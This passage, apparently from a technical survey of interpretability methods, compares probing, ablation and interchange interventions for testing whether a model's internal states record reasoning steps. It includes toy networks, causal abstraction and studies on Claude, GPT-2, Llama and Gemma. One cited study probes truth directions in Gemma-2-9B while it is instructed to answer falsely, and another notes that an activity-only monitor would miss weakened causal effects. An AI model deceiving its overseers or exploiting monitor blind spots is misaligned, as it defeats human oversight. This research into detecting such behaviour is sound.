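*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by starting from an already identified set of heads. The method removes that set and looks for other heads whose removal now matters more than it did before. For the sentence about Mary and John, removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original margin of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

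Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any test of single components in the undamaged model. Their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and this did not reveal the backups.

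A necessary set may still include components that did nothing in the original run, just as Billy's rock did nothing to the bottle in the preemption case. To find out what the model used, researchers can remove the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. This method wouldn't work if two states were both active and each sufficient, because holding one in place would preserve the answer. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this happening in a large language model, where several causes usually add up and each makes a measurable difference.

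Finding no effect is more informative when the same intervention has an effect elsewhere, as it did in Merin's experiment on capitals, because the intervention is then less likely to have been too weak.

### Why necessity does not give a meaning

Even if removing a state reliably ruins the sum, the replacement is natural and the random controls do no harm, the state could still hold something other than the 7. If the model calculates 2 × 3 + 2 × 4, for example, the state might hold the 6, and removing that would also ruin the sum.

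Removing only the direction that a probe for the 7 uses does not show whether the model computed a 7. If the probe gets the 7 by adding a stored 3 and a stored 4, removing that direction damages the record of both numbers. A model that computes 6 and 8 instead of 7 would then fail too.

Suppose a model calculates 2 × (3 + 4), and one of its internal states could hold either the 7 from adding 3 and 4 or the 6 from multiplying 2 by 3. A removal test only measures how much worse the answer gets, and losing either number would make it worse. Replacing the state's value with 9 gives more specific predictions. The model should answer 18 (2 × 9) if the state held the sum, but 17 (9 + 8) if it held the 6.

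## Counterfactual sensitivity: whether state and answer change together

Replacing the 7 in the state with a 9 tests whether the answer changes when the state changes. A researcher can also test whether the state changes when the problem changes, and a state can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

To test input-side counterfactual sensitivity, the researcher edits the problem and checks whether the reader finds the new correct value, such as 9 for 2 × (5 + 4). The reader should also still find 7 after edits that leave the sum unchanged, such as 6 × (3 + 4) and 2 × (5 + 2). It would fail on the first if it were detecting the final answer, and on the second if it were detecting the first number in the brackets.

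To test state-side counterfactual sensitivity, the researcher leaves the problem alone, writes another value into the state, and checks whether the answer becomes what that value implies. Let $h(x)$ be the state on problem $x$, $R$ the reader and $s(x)$ the correct value of the step. Let $M(x;\, h \leftarrow v)$ be the model's answer after someone writes the value $v$ into the state, and $F(x, v)$ the answer that follows from $v$ by the remaining steps, which is $2v$ for this sum. The two conditions are

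$$R(h(x')) = s(x') \;\;\text{(input side)}, \qquad M(x;\, h \leftarrow v) = F(x, v) \;\;\text{(state side)},$$

for edited problems $x'$ and new values $v$. In practice, a researcher reports how often each one holds.

Checking that a model's internal state changes with the input adds fairly little once a probe can decode the reasoning step from that state, because a probe that is right on new problems has already tracked the step across many inputs. Targeted edits to the input mainly catch probes that rely on something that usually accompanies the step. They can't show that later layers use what the probe finds.

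### A copy that nothing reads

A tiny network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* makes the difference easy to see. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first value, $h_1$, is an unused copy of the input. If the input changes from 3 to 5, $h_1$ does too, so it passes the input-side test. But if someone writes a 5 into $h_1$ while the input is 3, the output is still 3. The country at the last token in Merin's experiment behaved the same way.

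The second value, $h_2$, is always 0, so it carries no information about the input. But setting it to 1 changes the output from 3 to 5. So the ability to steer a model by changing part of its state is not evidence that the model keeps a record there. Only $h_3$ both changes with the input and controls the output.

### Borrowing a state from another problem

Researchers don't know in advance which vector a model uses for 9, so they have the model produce one. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on a second problem, called the source, and copy the part of the activation that they think holds the sum. They then use it to replace the same part of the activation during a run on the original problem, called the base. The operation is the same as resampling in an ablation study, but here the researchers predict a particular new answer.

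A well-chosen source makes rival hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the base is 2 × (3 + 4) and the source is 3 × (1 + 8).

| What the copied part holds | Value in the source | Predicted answer to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the numbers in brackets | 9 | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| First number in brackets | 1 | 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 |
| Second number in brackets | 8 | 2 × (3 + 8) = 22 |
| Outer number times first number | 3 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
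| Final answer | 27 | 27 |
| Nothing that later layers use | none | 14 |

An answer of 18 is still ambiguous, because if the copied part holds the 1 and the 8 separately, later layers may add them and also reach 18. The researcher can check for this by looking for a smaller part whose replacement gives 10 or 22. If there is one, later layers are still using the separate numbers.

Researchers have made similar swaps in latent reasoning models. Some newer methods insert the new value by editing an English description of the activation or by swapping the activation's coordinates along directions associated with words.

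### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this kind of test into an account of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. The algorithm is the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. For the arithmetic problem, it has inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, an intermediate variable $Y = b + c$ and an output $Z = a \times Y$. The network is the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, and its variables are individual neurons.

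*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two models under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. The theory therefore also needs an alignment, which gives each high-level variable $X$ its own group of neurons, $\Pi_X$, and a map $\pi_X$ from the group's values to values of $X$. Groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. For an intermediate variable like $Y$, the map is found by running the network. For example, it assigns 7 to the values the group takes on 2 × (3 + 4). If the group takes exactly the same values on a problem whose sum is 9, the alignment fails before any intervention.

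Each interchange intervention $i$ on the network then has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm. Swapping the neurons for $Y$, for example, corresponds to setting $Y$ to the source problem's sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big].$$

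Here $P$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws interventions, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. This score treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. But it depends on $P$. If the base and the source are always the same problem, the score is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Four neurons in the first hidden layer represent whether the first pair matches, and four others represent whether the second does. If the base is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the output is "false". Replacing the values of the first four neurons with those from a run in which the first pair was a square and a triangle should change the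 output to "true". The network's output matched the algorithm's on every interchange, including those that combined a base with two different sources.

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore often rotate the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those, and rotate it back. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the result is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot v\big)\, v.$$

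Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training. It adjusts the directions, but not the network, until swapping activations along them produces the answers that the algorithm predicts. DAS can therefore find variables spread over many neurons, but the training favours any directions that produce those answers, whatever the reason they work.

### Dallas and Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known swap in a commercial language model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

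To find candidate steps, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder as a substitute for the model's MLPs. Few of its 30 million features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how active features influence one another and the answer. The Dallas graph had a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote the word "Austin".

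They then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on a separate group of features that promotes naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed that group, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

The researchers' main test checked whether changing the prompt changed the model's internal state, and whether changing that state changed the answer. When the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, features for California replaced those for Texas. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

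This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the US state. It doesn't show that this was the only route, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning existed alongside a shortcut. The researchers also chose how strongly to activate the new features, rather than simply copying them from one run to another, and needed stronger activation in some cases where the replacement wasn't a US state.

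The result also depends on the substitute model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the features for Texas and California belong to the transcoder, so an explanation based on them is first of all an explanation of the transcoder. The swap reduces this problem because the original model produced "Sacramento", and a substitute that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. It doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers still used the transcoder's features to choose what to change.

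Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and the original model's output as the most important check. Their intervention method fixes some internal effects in advance, so those effects would match the graph whatever Haiku was doing. They say that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases.

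### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap along a direction can change the answer in just the right way even if the model doesn't use that direction. In their three-value network, take the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along $v$ gives

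$$(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3), \qquad y = 2 \times 1 + 3 = 5.$$

The output is exactly what it would be if $v$ carried the input. The direction also passes the input-side test, because its $h_1$ part varies with the input. But $h_1$ is a copy of the input that doesn't affect the output, and $h_2$ is normally 0. The swap takes a difference in $h_1$ and writes part of it into $h_2$, which activates a pathway that ordinary runs don't use.

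This could happen in the MLPs of real models. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden values but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the sentence about Mary and John, where the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to search for a direction carrying this information in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found contributed little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer.

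The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed. The figures in brackets are the share of cases in which the model switched to the other name.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
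| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

For the residual stream, "unread" means not read by the three attention heads that do most of the name copying. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect without the unread part, whereas the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned.

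*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the test and the evidence. It shows that the test can reject a direction that carries the signal. In the three-value network, $h_3$ carries the signal, but removing its unread part leaves only 20% of the effect of a swap, so a swap that should change the output from 1 to 5 changes it only to 1.8.

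That figure comes from leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Stretching that part back to length 1 gives it the full effect, but the same is true of the remaining part of the misleading direction. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network at either length. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is partly artificial here, since rotating the hidden values makes the misleading direction look like the real carrier. They argue that real models differ because attention heads and MLPs have recognisably different functions.

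Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% in GPT-2 as a failure to find anything. Their own experiments often scored much higher, including around 85% on a reasoning task with the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

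Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on recalling facts. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, then tested each direction on the same pair. Such a direction may just make the model return the source's answer. This criticism doesn't explain the MLP result in the experiment on names, because there they tested on new names and sentence patterns.

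Despite the dispute, DAS is still reasonably credible on the residual stream. Wu and colleagues also found the position of the repeated name there, with about 70% interchange accuracy. A successful swap along a direction inside an MLP is weaker evidence, especially if swapping the MLP's whole activation has no effect. The MLP could still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP where such a direction exists.

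### Maps that can match anything

Rotations are a limited kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it, given these assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
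- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

The second assumption is the property that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the final vectors of standard text-generating models, and it is a problem here for the same reason it made mutual information useless. If an activation identifies the problem, a sufficiently complex map can look up what the algorithm's variable should be on that problem. After a swap, the reverse map can choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

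Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using sentences like the one about Mary and John and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that couldn't do the task, though less accurately. A larger model in the same family began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task and came close to perfect only once training had finished.

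Non-linear maps can also remove evidence of where a step takes place. On a version of the task with two pairs, linear maps matched a small trained network much less closely in its third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps matched it nearly perfectly in every layer.

This objection can be partly answered, because the theorem proves only that a matching map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples and use it on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. But their maps did generalise to new test examples in the main experiments, so the test has to include values the map has never seen, not just new sentences.

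### Restrictions that make the test informative

Limiting the map to rotations rules out most lookup tables, and Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think a model stores the variable linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. The lack of examples in language models is only moderately reassuring, because most studies have searched with linear maps.

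Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features and so produce a false match for the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, a map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are the safest choice, but they may miss a real step, since they failed to recover anything meaningful on tasks that needed more flexible maps.

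The researcher should choose the type of map before seeing the results and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search does as well on random weights, its success is weak evidence of what the trained model learned. For the worked sum, the test problems should include intermediate values that were missing from the training set, and the predicted answer should differ from both the base run's answer and the source run's. Otherwise, a direction that copies "27" from one run to the other could pass the test.

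It also helps to make the swap in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and to use other evidence about which components write to the direction and which read from it. In the experiment on names, they found that the attention heads already known to detect the repeated name wrote to the direction DAS had found. The optimiser had used only the final answer, without any information about those heads.

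Even a well-supported result may apply only to the kind of input tested. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features of GPT-2 Small that respond to particular names, then changed the content words, used new names and reworded the prompts. The features' effects on the answer weakened substantially, even where their activity pattern stayed the same. A monitor that measured only their activity would not have detected this weakening.

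## How the three criteria can disagree

When two tests of a large model disagree, it is hard to tell which one to believe, because nobody knows beforehand what the tests should find. A network with three input bits is small enough that every result can be calculated exactly, and five versions of it are enough to show that the three criteria can disagree.

### Three bits and a hidden step

The inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent random bits. The XOR of two bits, written $\oplus$, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has to work out

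$$s = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y = s \oplus x_3,$$

where $s$ is the hidden step and $y$ is the answer. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the step is 1 and the answer is 0. Left alone, every version of the network answers correctly.

In each version, a researcher tests one unit, a single number $u$ inside the network. The probe column gives the accuracy of the best possible probe that uses only $u$. The zeroing column gives the share of answers still right after the researcher sets $u$ to 0. For the last column, the researcher replaces $u$ with its value from a random problem with the opposite value of $s$, and the swap succeeds if the answer becomes $(1-s) \oplus x_3$. Guessing would score 50% in the first two columns.

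| Unit | What it holds | How the network gets its answer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy after zeroing | Swap success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used unit | $s$ | $u \oplus x_3$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Unread copy | $s$ | from another unit that holds $s$ | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One of two copies | $s$, as does $u'$ | $\max(u, u') \oplus x_3$ | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Masked unit | $s \oplus k$, with $k$ in another unit | $u \oplus k \oplus x_3$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
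| Constant | always 1 | $(u \times s) \oplus x_3$, with $s$ in another unit | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The unit the network uses meets all three criteria. Zeroing it leaves half the answers right because the unit is already 0 when $s$ is 0. The network gives wrong answers only when $s$ is 1.

The unread copy behaves like the unused value in Makelov and colleagues' three-value network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example using addition, in which a unit holds a partial sum but its output weight is zero.

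When the network has two copies of $s$ and takes the larger, zeroing one does no harm because the other still supplies $s$. Zeroing both lowers accuracy to 50%. Swapping one copy flips the answer only when $s$ is 0, because the swap puts in a 1 and raises the maximum to 1. When $s$ is 1, the swap puts in a 0 and the other copy keeps the maximum at 1. Mueller recommends writing high values into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, which here would reveal a copy that zeroing misses.

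The masked unit stores $u = s \oplus k$, where $s$ is the step and $k$ is a random bit unrelated to the problem. Whatever $s$ is, $u$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a probe that sees only $u$ can't predict $s$ better than chance. The network can recover $s$ because it also has $k$. Swapping $u$ alone brings in the other problem's step masked with that problem's random bit, so the swap succeeds only when the two problems' random bits match. Swapping both units together always succeeds. A probe that sees both units can recover $s$, but it has to be nonlinear. A linear probe trained in the usual way does best by ignoring both bits.

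In information theory, information held in two copies is called redundant, and information that exists only in a combination is called synergistic. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a bit masked by random noise as its example of synergy.

The constant is 1 on every problem, so it carries no information and swapping it between problems changes nothing. Zeroing it severely reduces accuracy because it multiplies $s$ by 0. Replacing it with its mean or a resampled value would leave accuracy at 100%, since both are also 1.

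The two swap scores of 50% have different causes, which one more test can distinguish. The researcher replaces $u$ with its value from a problem that has the same value of $s$, which should leave the answer unchanged. The answer never changes when $u$ is one of two copies, but it flips half the time when $u$ is the masked unit.

### Which criteria imply which

The unread copy of $s$ meets only the criterion of decodable content, and the constant meets only causal necessity, so neither criterion implies either of the others. Meeting both still doesn't guarantee that a swap will work. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the unread copy and the constant. A probe can decode the step from the copy with 100% accuracy, and zeroing the whole state halves the network's accuracy because it removes the constant. Swapping the whole state does nothing, because the network doesn't use the copy and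 the constant is the same for every input.

Real activations can be mixed in this way. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely and split the direction that a truth probe reads in the model into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

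If a swap always succeeds, the state must have decodable content, provided that the swapped states all come from ordinary runs and that different values of the step always lead to different answers on the base problem. Anyone could then read the step from a state by inserting it into a problem with a known $x_3$ and looking at the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues count this implication as an advantage of interchange interventions over probes. A linear probe might still fail, however, because this method uses the rest of the network to decode the state. The argument also needs a restricted way of choosing what to swap, because Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can make swaps succeed in random networks.

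Reliable swaps also imply necessity if the researcher ablates by resampling. In the three-bit network, a randomly chosen replacement has the opposite $s$ half the time. If a share $\sigma$ of swaps with the opposite $s$ succeed, then

$$\text{accuracy after resampling} \le 1 - \frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

This gives 50% for the used unit and 75% for one of two copies. The 75% matches the actual figure, although zeroing the same unit left accuracy at 100%.

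Successful swaps don't guarantee that zeroing a unit will do damage. Suppose a unit stores a reasoning step as −1 or 1, and the network uses a backup copy whenever the unit is 0. Every swap succeeds, yet zeroing does no damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simple model that the success of a swap and the damage from an ablation depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that changing behaviour by changing some components doesn't justify calling them "the mechanism", since other routes may work equally well.

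*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two tests. Copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. In the paper's example, a small circuit that processes the words "Nobel Peace", the necessity test identifies the word embeddings, an attention head and a neuron, while the sufficiency test identifies only the neuron.

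If a state is necessary under resampling, it differs between problems in a way that affects the model's output, which rules out the constant. It may still be impossible to read the step from that state alone, because the masked unit also meets this criterion.

Decodable content implies input-side sensitivity only if the probe's test problems include the edits in question. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, give an example from a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe explained 95% of the variation in how much of a task remained. But when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, such as from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same, the probe's output barely changed. A second probe, trained on edited instructions at a later layer, did respond to such changes,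 but explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary runs. Pushing the activation along the first probe's direction didn't make the robot act as if it were further through the task. The researchers didn't report the same test for the second probe, so the signal that responds to the instruction may still affect the robot's actions.

### Constants, copies and masks in trained networks

Language models contain something very similar to the constant unit. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than typical ones and nearly the same for every input. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that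 carry these numbers, which adds a nearly fixed amount to the attention output.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Setting the massive activations to zero raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441, while replacing them with their means left it at 7.26. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, so not every model depends on such constants.

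In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Their results partly match the example of the unread copy. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the direction it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Stopping the model from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random position. However, further interventions inside the attention layer suggested that the depth directions help determine where the model attends, so part of the model may still read the depth.

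The evidence on redundancy and synergy is less direct. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how redundant or synergistic their activity was while models generated text. Adding noise lowered scores on mathematics problems most when applied to the most synergistic heads and least when applied to the most redundant ones. This fits the three-bit results, but the ranking was based on the size of each head's output over time, not on any particular reasoning step.

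### Counting objects in an image

One trained network shows the disagreement in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes a vector for each one, much as a language model does for tokens. The network produces its answer from an extra vector, called CLS, that gathers information from the whole image. They trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes, and it made no errors.

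In one experiment on a network that counts shapes, researchers paired an image of two shapes with a copy in which one shape was missing. They copied the vector for the shape that appears in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though both images had a shape at that position. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes at that depth could recover the total only poorly from shape patches.

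The results reversed in the final layers, where probes on the shape patches were more than 90% accurate but swapping those vectors no longer changed the answer. Probes on CLS predicted the count with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the CLS vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still adding evidence from the patches to CLS, so later additions override a swapped CLS vector. On their account, this transfer is over by the final layers, and the count left in the patches resembles the unread copy.

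The middle-layer patches are harder to classify. The count could be spread over several patches, as with the masked unit, or held in a form that a linear probe can't read. The patches may also hold only a rough signal for "more". Such a signal could shift the network's output from 1 towards 2, which is what the main swap test measured, without being precise enough for the probe to identify the exact count. Results with more shapes support this interpretation. Copying a rectangle's vector from a three-shape image into a one-shape image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images in a single trained network, so the pattern needs testing elsewhere.

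### Reading and changing a parent concept

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used the same directions to test decoding and steering. For chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, they estimated a direction for each parent concept in the activations for its children. Their accuracy score is the share of new children whose activation best matches the right parent's direction. For their causality score, they subtracted the right parent's direction, added another parent's, and counted a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. Despite its name, this score measures state-side sensitivity and doesn't test necessity.

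| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, causality | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The gap between the accuracy and causality scores means little because they are on different scales. Accuracy requires a choice among many parents, while causality compares only two, starting with the wrong one favored. Comparing the same score across domains is more useful. Qwen3 14B's accuracy is slightly higher for organisms than for locations, yet its causality score is less than a quarter as high. Directions learned in one domain also often worked for decoding in another, but were much less effective for steering there.

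Sakata and colleagues checked that the directions themselves mattered by comparing them with random directions of the same size. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real directions succeeded 56% of the time and the random ones 0.14%. But the test for success was fairly lenient. After the edits, the new parent ranked first among all the candidates in only 31.1% of cases.

### When the method causes the disagreement

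A low steering score may mean that the model doesn't use the information, or that the researcher pushed along the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrated the second possibility with Llama-2-7B, which earlier work had shown to have a usable direction for a person's year of birth. They trained probes to predict the year with different penalties $\lambda$ on large weights. If $c$ is a direction's covariance with the year, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations along it and $n$ the number of examples, the probe gives that direction the weight

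$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

A probe trained without a penalty can put a huge weight on a direction along which activations hardly vary, because of a tiny, accidental correlation. The unpenalized probe had a prediction error of 0.067, compared with 0.25 for the penalized probe that steered best. But swapping activations between people along the unpenalized probe's direction left the model's predicted decade as far from the target as no swap at all (a squared error of 13.7). Swapping along the penalized probe's direction cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 that DAS reached by training on swaps directly.

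Emneby and colleagues scored the Llama probes on the data used to train them, which inflates the score of the probe without a penalty. But the same reversal appeared in a toy network for which they used every possible input of up to eight symbols, so overfitting to a sample can't be the whole explanation.

Removal and replacement can also disagree when they are built from the same probes. Canby and colleagues scored methods on how completely they changed a target property in BERT's final layer. A method that writes in a new value scored 1.0, while a removal method built from the same probes scored 0.35. A researcher could therefore find that replacement changes the answer and removal doesn't, because the removal left much of the property in place.

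Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes swaps work best, even if this lowers decoding accuracy somewhat. A researcher who does this has used those swaps to select the direction, so they need new problems to test whether the model uses it.

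## From carrying information to recording a step

Suppose a model answers "16" to 2 × (3 + 4) because it wrongly adds 3 and 4 to get 8, then doubles it. A state that holds this 8 matches what the model computed, even though the correct sum is 7. Tests of decodable content usually compare the state with the correct sum, so they would count the 8 as a failure. But a faithful record of the model's reasoning has to include the 8.

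### Signs and representations

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave a strict definition of carrying information. A signal $r$ carries the information that $F$ is true if

$$P(F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. On this definition, information can't be false. If the tank was empty, the gauge did not carry the information that there was petrol in it, wherever the needle pointed.

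A probe's accuracy is a looser measure. A probe that is right 95% of the time reduces uncertainty on average, but Dretske argued that an average can measure only how much information a channel carries, not the content of any one signal.

Smoke and tree rings carry information without anyone intending them to. In Feser's (2010) summary of Dretske's later work, spots on the face are a natural sign of measles, and a natural sign can't misrepresent anything. A narrow tree ring is usually a sign of a dry year. If insects stripped the tree in a wet year, the ring would be narrow too. It wouldn't be false, but a person who took it as evidence of drought would be mistaken.

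A representation can be false because it has a function that it can fail to perform. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so only the thermometer can misrepresent it. A diary can also be wrong, since its writer means the entries to describe what happened.

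A latent state could get a function from training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped reduce prediction errors during training, much as the function of a heart depends on what natural selection favoured. By this standard, a state that later layers use to reach the answer has a function, but an unused copy of that state does not, because the copy never affected the model's predictions.

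It can still be unclear which function a state has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske illustrated this with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection would have favoured the magnets either way.

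The same thing could happen in a model trained only on problems of the form 2 × (b + c). The sum in brackets is always half the answer, so training gives no reason to prefer "the sum" to "half the answer" as the content of a state that holds 7. Dretske answered this problem for animals by arguing that they can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, which rules out the narrower descriptions. Critics replied that an animal's learning ends at death. The same objection applies to a model, because its training ends too. Training on other multipliers would distinguish "the sum" from "half the answer", though other descriptions might still fit.

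### Standards for language models

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns ideas like these into three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

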